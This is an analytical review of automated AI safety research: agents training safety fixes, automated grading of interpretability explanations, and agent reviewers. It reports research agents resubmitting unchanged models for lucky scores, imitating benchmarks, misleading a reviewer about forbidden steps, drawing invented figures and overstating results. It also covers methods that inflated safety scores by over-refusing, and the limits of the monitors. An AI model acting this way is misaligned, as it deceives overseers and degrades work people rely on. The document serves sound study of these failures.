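The hidden benchmark also stopped being a pure test when Chen and colleagues used it to choose which leading methods to study further. They acknowledge this and treat Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations, as the final test because they did not use its results to select anything. In the audits, the chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

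For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The audits scored behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

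Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved almost all of the improvement. On deception, the winning method scored higher than an average one on the benchmark but did no better in the audit. The method near the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score, but it made the model more deceptive than before training.

This pattern could have an innocent explanation. These models may be too small to become much safer in half an hour of training, or the gains may continue too slowly to show up with only four methods per failure. But the same pattern would also appear if the benchmark score tracks real behaviour at first and gradually becomes a worse measure of it. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. For now, it seems safer to trust these scores to separate bad methods from decent ones than to separate decent ones from the best.

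### Looking safer by refusing more

A model can get a better safety score by refusing to answer. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods scored much higher than the accepted ones on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, they closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted methods. Some of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

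The same thing happened at a larger scale, when twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion weights and another twelve on one with 72 billion. They optimised a combined Petri score for ten kinds of harm. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected method scored 48.0. Of 73 rejections, 69 were at least partly for refusing too much. On the larger model, 84 of 90 rejections were at least partly for this reason, and the four highest-scoring submissions had also lost some ability to do school arithmetic.

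Without the check on refusals, the agents working on the smaller model could have reported more than twice the score for a much less useful model. Even with the check, both accepted winners were right at the limit. This is a general problem with such checks, because when slightly more refusals raise the score, an agent has a reason to go as far as the check allows.

Chen and colleagues knew about this side effect and wrote a check for it. Their checks of general ability in the main experiments were cruder. These covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered measured instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Every method passed because each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that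 the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

### Frozen papers and code monitors

The agents had to write up each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't invent a reason afterwards for whatever happened to work. People can also read these papers when there are too many methods to rerun.

But freezing the papers doesn't stop an agent from submitting a hundred of them and highlighting the one that worked. A good result also doesn't confirm the paper's explanation for it. The winning paper on deception proposed training the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It argued that this would force the model to respond to whether the statement was true. The high score shows that the whole method worked. To find out whether the pairs were the reason, somebody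 would have to train the model without them and compare the scores.

The monitors checked the code before each run and searched the agent's transcript for cheating afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each part of the transcript for suspicious behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 read the flagged transcripts in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%.

In 26 of these 39 runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the reported method for a failure.

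The attempts to imitate benchmarks show that locking the test data away isn't enough. Many of the benchmarks are public and the agents knew their names, so an agent could imitate one from general knowledge without opening a forbidden file. File permissions protect the actual test items, but an imitation can be caught only by a reader who recognises the resemblance.

That reader was usually the same model as the researcher. The 2.4% therefore counts only cheating that Sonnet 5 found suspicious and Opus 4.8 recognised as cheating. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about human approval also applies to automated reviewers, because any cheating that gets past them is the kind they miss.

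Chen and colleagues don't report how much cheating the monitors missed. If the monitors caught half of it, the true rate was about 5%, and if they caught a tenth, it was about 24%. Planting known violations in some transcripts would help estimate the share they miss. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to be explicit in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

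A simple check would make the result less dependent on the monitors. The main findings rest on about ten of the 1,601 methods, and people could read those ten closely, retrain them from scratch and look for anything the monitors had missed. This would show whether the reported methods were sound, though not how often agents cheat.

### A comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained each with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

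The comparison favours the agents. They saw a score after every attempt, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. This feedback matters a great deal because the scores are combined with a geometric mean, so a good idea can score zero overall if it neglects one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Laboratory researchers with more time and a stronger incentive might also have had better ideas. Chen and colleagues accept most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

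The most striking figures in Anthropic's summary are for deception, where the agents' best results from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, and the average across all the human proposals was 20%. According to the summary, the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal must therefore have closed over 60% of the gap, whether "20% better" means 20 percentage points or a fifth more. It was also quite similar to the agents' method, as both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

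Luck also inflates the agents' figure, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Each benchmark has about 200 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the untrained model scored 50%, that error is about 6% of the gap between its score and a perfect one. Combining three such benchmarks reduces the error to about 3.5% of the gap.

The highest of 150 independent, normally distributed errors is about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. So if all 150 methods were equally good, the winner's score would be about nine percentage points too high. If the methods' true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of ten points, the winner's score would be only about three points too high, because it would probably have won partly by being a better method.

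These rough figures suggest that luck explains some, but probably not all, of the agents' lead on deception. The agents' lead over the average proposal is much too large to be luck. The result fits the claim that agents have better ideas less well than it fits the division of labour that Chen and colleagues recommend, in which agents search widely and people develop the most promising methods.

### Training a newer model

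Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to how a laboratory would want to use automated researchers. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after full production training.

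The winning set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Published alignment pipelines for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. This is a strong result for so little data, but the early version had already learned something from its initial training, and it's unclear how much of the result depends on that.

The experiment was meant to represent a weaker model aligning a stronger successor. But on one index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with a large difference in ability.

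The bigger limitation is that the agent optimised the Petri score. In the main experiments, Petri was the only test that nobody had used to select anything, so it gave good evidence that the benchmark gains were real. Here, the 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts to improve that score. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested, which ruled out two obvious ways of gaming the audit. But they had no separate hidden test to show whether the improvement went beyond what Petri measures.

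Production training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures, so it could be much more useful than the seven-point difference suggests, and the experiment wouldn't show it.

### A narrower title

Anthropic published the August study on the 28th under the headline *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. The later version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

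Other changes go in the same direction. The first version of the paper said the methods worked "while preserving general capability", and the later one says "largely preserving". The original blog post argued that this kind of research was fairly safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version says that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance determine this, rather than open-ended human judgement.

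The new wording is more accurate. People chose the benchmarks, and for each one they read about 25 questions and 25 model answers to check that it measured the right behaviour. On some benchmarks, a language model grades the answers. The agents' results depend on these earlier decisions, though not on a person judging each method. An agent can't tell from its score whether a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

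The narrower title also fits what the study can support. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first problem for future work, because the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a proper test. If the agents built such a test, somebody would have to check it as well as the methods that did well on it.

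### Related experiments

Several other papers from 2026 study the same problem in other settings, but none reruns Anthropic's experiments. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* looks at agents that design their own experiments, evaluate them and report the results. It warns that a research claim can pass an automated review without being valid, and that fabricated results may leave no trace in the code. It recommends tests that use criteria and evidence outside the agents' control.

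By that standard, Chen and colleagues' separate evaluator is one of their best safeguards. Their agents submitted a trained model rather than results, so they couldn't simply make up a score. The monitor's verdict is weaker evidence, because it relies on one copy of a model interpreting what another copy did. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies how well language models detect reward hacking in research transcripts, cites a finding that existing tests may overestimate such monitors. These tests tend to use short transcripts and a narrow range of hacks. An agent that has worked for two days leaves a very long transcript, with many more places for a violation to go unnoticed.

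Another option is to fix weaknesses in the program that assigns the score. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a way to do this, then tests the repaired program against stronger agents that had no part in the repairs. Wen and colleagues patched their environment as they found hacks, but the agents found new ones. Testing the patches on a stronger agent would give some indication of how long they might last.

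Optimising a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and kept the versions that did best on a set of tasks. Nobody selected for less hacking, but on a different kind of task, writing fast low-level code, the rate of hacking fell from 55% for the first version to 39% for an intermediate one and 32% for the last. A human-designed version hacked 39% of the time. However, the test covered only 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases, and the experiment doesn't show which changes caused it.

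How people instruct the agents may matter too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave Claude-based research agents access to validation data and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues' agents had no such access and were forbidden to use benchmark data, which may partly explain why their gains held up better.

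The same work also suggests having one agent search for a good method and pass a short description of it to a second agent, which gets the training data but not the validation data, the first agent's code or its transcript. If the first agent succeeded by fitting quirks of the validation data, the second shouldn't be able to reproduce that success from a short description. Chen and colleagues already have a written paper for each method, so they could give the winning papers to fresh agents and see whether they reproduce the gains. That would catch gains that came from a lucky seed or depended on something the paper left out. It wouldn't catch the shortcut from the April study, because "pick the most common answer" fits in a very short description.

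## Can explanations of a model's internals be graded automatically?

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that already had a score. An agent that studies the inside of a network usually produces a sentence, such as "this feature responds to legal language", and researchers have to score that sentence before agents can compete to improve it. They usually do this by giving the sentence to another model and measuring how well that model can predict the network's activations from it.

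### Explaining GPT-2's neurons

The method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. GPT-4 first sees five passages that strongly activate a neuron. Each has 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and each token comes with the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 gets only this explanation and some new text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

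$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means they are useless. The scale doesn't matter, so predictions that are always half the true value still score 1.

OpenAI compared correlation scoring with ablation scoring, which takes more compute. Ablation scoring replaces the real activations in GPT-2 with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that the method also requires the predictions to have the right scale. OpenAI judged correlation a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring.

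GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, but human explanations were still better. OpenAI also warned that the method only describes which text activates a neuron. For a neuron that is active on full stops, the explanation "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron makes the network start the next word with a capital letter or counts sentences.

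### A good score for a poor explanation

The score also depends heavily on which passages are used to test the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that OpenAI scored each explanation on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Suppose a model sees only the strongest examples and explains the neuron as "words about winter". With invented numbers, the test might look like this:

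| Text | Word | Real activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | ski | 10 | 9 |
| | snow | 9 | 10 |
| | slope | 8 | 7 |
| Random | tax | 0 | 0 |
| | table | 0 | 0 |
| | Thursday | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen to test the explanation | husky | 4 | 0 |
| | wolf | 3 | 0 |
| | poodle | 3 | 0 |
| | January | 0 | 7 |
| | scarf | 0 | 7 |
| | frost | 0 | 8 |

The explanation scores 0.99 on the first six words but 0.48 on all twelve, because it is too vague to rule out January and too narrow to cover dogs. Random text is unlikely to reveal either mistake, because few passages mention scarves or huskies.

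Real explanations can be vaguer than this one. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a feature that is active on phrases such as "said in a statement" and "said in an email". A model explained it as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Most English paragraphs contain prepositional phrases, yet the explanation scored 0.84 and 0.76 on two common tests.

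### From neurons to millions of features

Those two tests come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an open-source pipeline for explaining the features of sparse autoencoders. The pipeline runs a model on ten million tokens of text and records when each feature is active. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, then reads 40 short examples for each feature and writes an explanation.

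Features are inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues mainly test whether a model can use an explanation to tell text where the feature is active from text where it isn't. In *detection*, the model reads the explanation and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. An explanation that gives the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so running both tests helps catch it.

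By their estimates, writing a million explanations costs $200 and scoring them all by fuzzing costs about $6,800. The total is about $7,000, compared with the $25 million of human labour estimated earlier for a dictionary of that size. Prices vary with the set-up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), explaining and scoring 540 features cost about $50, or roughly $93,000 per million, and $45 of the $50 went on scoring. In both cases, checking explanations costs far more than writing them, the reverse of what Leike expects for research in general. The difference hardly matters here because both steps are so cheap, but it would if every explanation needed a stricter test.

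Paulo and colleagues tested whether the scores match human judgement by having people rate 81 explanations against passages of text. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by OpenAI's method at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This is fairly good agreement, but the people, like the automated methods, were judging whether an explanation fitted some text, so they would have missed a wrong account of what the feature does in the network.

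The pipeline also has the problem from the winter example. When the explaining model saw only the examples with the strongest activations, it wrote short, specific explanations that did not fit weaker ones. When it saw examples of every strength, its explanations covered more cases, but some were too broad to be informative.

### Highly rated explanations under stricter tests

Huang and colleagues looked for mistakes in explanations that tests on random text don't reveal. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other passages that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the text where the explanations predicted activity, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text where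 the neurons were active.

The explanations did contain information, because explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on the same combined measure. But GPT-4's original scores correlated at only 0.1 with the results of the stricter test. This may partly be because all 300 explanations had originally scored between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much correlation. Even so, someone choosing among the best-rated explanations would learn very little from the score.

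Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active only on "2000". Suppose GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%. The explanation would almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A different test is to run the pipeline on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the fuzzing scores for the random networks were similar to those for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.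 As a control, they gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

The explanations of the random networks can still be correct. A random network represents the same word in the same way each time, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and "the word 'bank'" can be an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while those of trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A good score can therefore show that an explanation correctly describes when a feature is active, but not that the network learned anything interesting.

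*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also compares a trained network with a random one. Explanation scores were slightly higher for the trained network. The difference was clearer with probes, which were 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% accurate on the random one. But the random network scored higher on another test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, so a more complicated measure doesn't automatically solve the problem.

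### Passing without reading the explanation

An explanation doesn't deserve credit for a score that someone could get without reading it. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked whether this was possible on fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. A typical test has twenty passages on which the feature is active and five on which it isn't. The pipeline cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always the one with the strongest activation.

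Xupeng Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Always answering "yes" would be right on 20 of 25 passages, so he used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones. Always answering "yes" gets 0.5 on this measure. Across 500 features, his rule got 0.979, and the language models that had read the explanations got 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so he reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on inactive passages were at random positions, the rule would still get 0.880.

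OpenAI's data from 2023 have a similar flaw, because the files list the most strongly activating passages first. On the 400 neurons he sampled, predicting activity on the first five passages and none on the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. He chose this rule after seeing the data, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

The language models don't seem to have exploited the ninth token, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a small model that Xupeng Chen trained on the stored passages lost 63% of its score when he tested it on ordinary text. The same kind of model, trained without any explanations, reached 83% of the first model's score on held-out stored passages. So the shortcut becomes a serious problem once something optimises the score, as the shortcuts in Anthropic's April study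 did.

He also cut passages at random places to remove the clue, and shuffled the explanations so each feature had the wrong one. A commercial model called Jev got a correlation of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones. The difference is much better evidence for the explanations than a higher score without the comparison. But 0.331 is modest, accounting for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

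*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the pipeline. If a laboratory compares scores from two pipelines, any difference may mostly reflect those choices rather than the quality of the explanations.

### An agent that explains circuits

An explanation of a circuit is harder to score because it has to describe what each component does for the others. Researchers have therefore compared agents' explanations with published ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to make this comparison, then examined how well the comparison measures the quality of an explanation.

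They used six published analyses of small or older language models:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who receives an object | GPT-2 Small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 attention heads | 7 |
| Completing a date with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads | 3 |
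| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 attention heads | 3 |
| Tracking which box holds an object | LLaMA-7B | 64 attention heads | 4 |

An MLP is a part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately. In the best-known task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". According to the published analysis, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others reduce attention to his name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

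The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, starts with 20 prompts and a list of the components in the circuit, so it doesn't have to find the circuit itself. It studies one component at a time. It can see which words an attention head attends to, translate the component's output into likely next words, and patch activations from one prompt into another. In each round it reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. On average it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds before settling on a description. Claude then grouped the components by function.

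GPT-5, acting as the judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones, and Haklay and colleagues counted how often the match was correct. They also counted how many components the agent had put in the right group, which needed no judge. The agent rarely matched the experts perfectly, but its scores were high enough to look competitive. A simpler system, which only gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, did about as well.

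### Why agreement with experts can mislead

Some of the disagreements may have been the experts' mistakes, in which case an agent would lose marks for reporting its findings accurately. According to the published analysis of Pythia-160M, one head attends to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking task, several heads that supposedly fetch the right object also didn't do so consistently.

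The comparison also leaves out how the agent reached its answer. When studying a head in the task with Mary and John, the agent wrote new prompts to see whether the head worked with other verbs and with companies instead of people. The one-pass system couldn't run such tests, but it got the same credit for the same final sentence.

The most serious problem is that Claude may have already known the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the circuit in GPT-2 Small without running any experiments, and it listed the types of head, their positions and what they do. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of this. Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the published paper, so a reader might not have suspected memorisation.

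Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking study, but when asked about it, Claude often guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one. Guessing well is easier when there are few options. The date task has only two published groups, one containing all the MLPs and the other all the attention heads, so an agent could sort every component correctly without running an experiment.

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the experimental results:

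$$\text{noisy result}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{original}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled}$$

With $\alpha=0$ Claude saw the real results, and with $\alpha=1$ it saw only shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially, so Claude was using the evidence at least partly. At lower values, Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or detected the pattern despite the noise, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

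Memorisation will probably become harder to rule out. The appendix to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the components and published roles for all six tasks, so models trained on it could learn every answer from one document.

### Swapping one component for another

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately swap the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's next-word predictions over 40 examples.

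A good group should contain heads that are close to each other and far from the heads in other groups. The *silhouette score* measures this. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$ gets 0.33, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. Haklay and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads, for five of the six tasks:

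| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who receives an object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The systems did better than random grouping on every task, so they found some real structure. But on most tasks they did much worse than the experts, a gap that was harder to see in the comparison with published explanations. They did especially poorly on the boxes task.

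The new score also tended to agree with the number of heads that a system had put in the expected groups, except in Pythia, where the two were almost unrelated. The score or the published groups could be wrong. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job on information that the network encodes differently, so swapping them would change the output even though they belong together.

A more basic limitation is that the test grades only the grouping. If an agent swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the heads that steer attention away from John, its score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the best of several runs. That would be useful, but the chosen run would then need a separate test.

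### Mechanisms with a known answer

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a network whose workings they already know. They can write a short program, for example to find the larger of two numbers, and convert it into the weights of a small transformer, so that they know what every component does. They could write a new program for each test to prevent the agent from recalling the answer, and add a few components that do nothing to measure how often the agent invents roles for them.

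In 2023, OpenAI's team made a simple version of this called "neuron puzzles", which are handmade patterns of activation, each with a known explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used them to compare ways of asking a model for an explanation. For real neurons, which had no known correct explanation, it measured how similar each explanation was to an existing one by GPT-4 on OpenAI's website. Unlike the puzzles, which can expose GPT-4's mistakes, this comparison rewards repeating them.

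The puzzles contain no network, however, so they only test whether a model can describe a pattern. According to Xupeng Chen's review of earlier work, later researchers have also checked explanations on functions with known descriptions. An agent can experiment on these functions, but they are much simpler than a trained model. People can also describe any mechanism they plant, while OpenAI warned that some neurons may represent concepts nobody has words for. Success on planted mechanisms would therefore show only that an agent can find familiar kinds of mechanisms.

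On an ordinary trained network, researchers can instead use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. If a neuron carries the year, then copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on numbers, verbs, times and places. The neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had more effect than randomly chosen ones on the number tasks, but about the same effect on the others. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the explanations had mostly missed the neurons that mattered.

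Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that changed the answer as predicted, which suggests that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Paulo and colleagues tried interventions on features. They turned a feature up, let the model write some text, and measured how much more likely a second model found the explanation after reading that text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{changed text})-\log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{normal text})\right]$$

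Real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones, and features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a random one. The method also identified the effects of some features that score poorly on the usual tests. For example, one feature makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it, and its detection score is only 0.6.

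This is more encouraging than the result for neurons, but the test is easier. Huang and colleagues specified in advance which word the model should produce, whereas here a second model only has to rate the explanation as more plausible after the intervention than before. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to explain, so they compare interventions of the same strength.

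### What a high score can establish

Explain-and-predict scoring checks predictions against the network's real activations, so a high score shows more than agreement between two models. It supports the claim that the explanation helps a particular model predict a feature's activity on a particular kind of text. The score counts as verification only if the text includes cases where the explanation is likely to fail, and if it is higher than the scores from a shuffled explanation and from the best rule that ignores explanations. To support a claim about what the feature does in the network, researchers also need to correctly predict the result of an intervention before running it.

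For the feature that supposedly responds to legal language, they could test formal letters that have nothing to do with law, as well as legal arguments in everyday words. If the feature responds to formal language in general, it should respond to the letters too. They could then turn the feature up while the model writes a recipe and see whether the recipe starts to sound like a contract.

When a judge only compares one explanation with another, a high score mainly shows that the two agree. The models may agree because they have read the same paper or because they interpret a vague phrase the same way. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations, and people can reasonably disagree about whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. If the explaining and predicting models happen to interpret the phrase the same way, the predictions will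 be accurate, but a person who reads the explanation may still misunderstand what the neuron does.

Agents can therefore search for explanations that predict activations well, as long as the tests continue to check for exceptions. Pfau goes further by rewarding only success on held-out prediction tasks, without grading the explanation's wording. Researchers don't yet have a comparable score for descriptions of circuits, so someone still has to read the agent's experiments and decide whether they support its conclusion.

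## Can AI agents review interpretability research?

In *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes several months of work with research agents and calls human verification the main bottleneck. An agent studying a network usually has no equivalent of software's pass-or-fail tests, so it has to judge for itself when an experiment is finished and whether to believe the result.

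Goodfire found that agents tend to be too optimistic. Some take shortcuts. For example, an agent that can't download a dataset may draw the figure it expected the data to produce. Others present failures as favorable results, for instance by calling an F1 score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) "meaningful signal" or by writing up only the one input in a hundred that worked. Agents also mistake bugs for breakthroughs and accept 100% accuracy without questioning it.

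Goodfire's remedy is a second agent that criticises the work, either afterwards or while the first agent is still running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire is not very worried about the experiments that remain unreviewed. It calls them "shallow" debt because people can work on related questions without them, whereas unreviewed software hinders everyone who has to change it. That seems right for a one-off experiment, but not when a later study or a safety assessment relies on the unreviewed result.

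### How long people would need

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) measured how long a proper review takes. It tested MechEvalAgent, the reviewing agent that Tan had described as work in progress, and had people review the same studies with the same checklists. The people averaged 2.2 hours per study, including the time to rerun it. They took an hour to review each attempt by an agent to replicate a known result, and more than three hours to review each study by human researchers.

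As an illustration, suppose that each of the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study needed a review of average length:

$$1{,}601\times2.2\approx3{,}500\text{ hours}$$

That is about 88 weeks of full-time work for one person, or roughly $530,000 at $150 an hour. Those methods were training methods with scores, not interpretability studies, so the true figure could be quite different.

MechEvalAgent usually finishes reviewing an agent-written study in under half an hour, and many copies can run at once. But a person should still check the failures it reports, which was about four per study. At ten minutes per failure, checking 1,601 studies would take about 1,050 hours. Automated review would then save 70% of the human work, but only if people could safely ignore everything it passed.

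### What the reviewer gets and what it checks

Each study must include a plan, code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. The plan lets the reviewer check whether the researcher quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave nicer results. If an agent did the study, MechEvalAgent also reads the instructions people gave the agent. Bai and colleagues took the goals and methods for studies by people from the published papers.

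Specialised agents then work through yes-or-no checklists on three subjects.

The reviewer assesses *coherence* by checking whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code implements the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to matter. It also looks for reasons behind the main choices and for error bars or statistical tests.

To check *reproducibility*, one agent runs the code and looks for errors. A second repeats the experiment in a fresh session, working from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the answer. A third compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.

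For *generalisation*, an agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. The agent may try up to three alternative models or datasets, and one success is enough. This is a low bar. If a false finding had a 30% chance of appearing to hold on each attempt, it would pass about 66% of the time.

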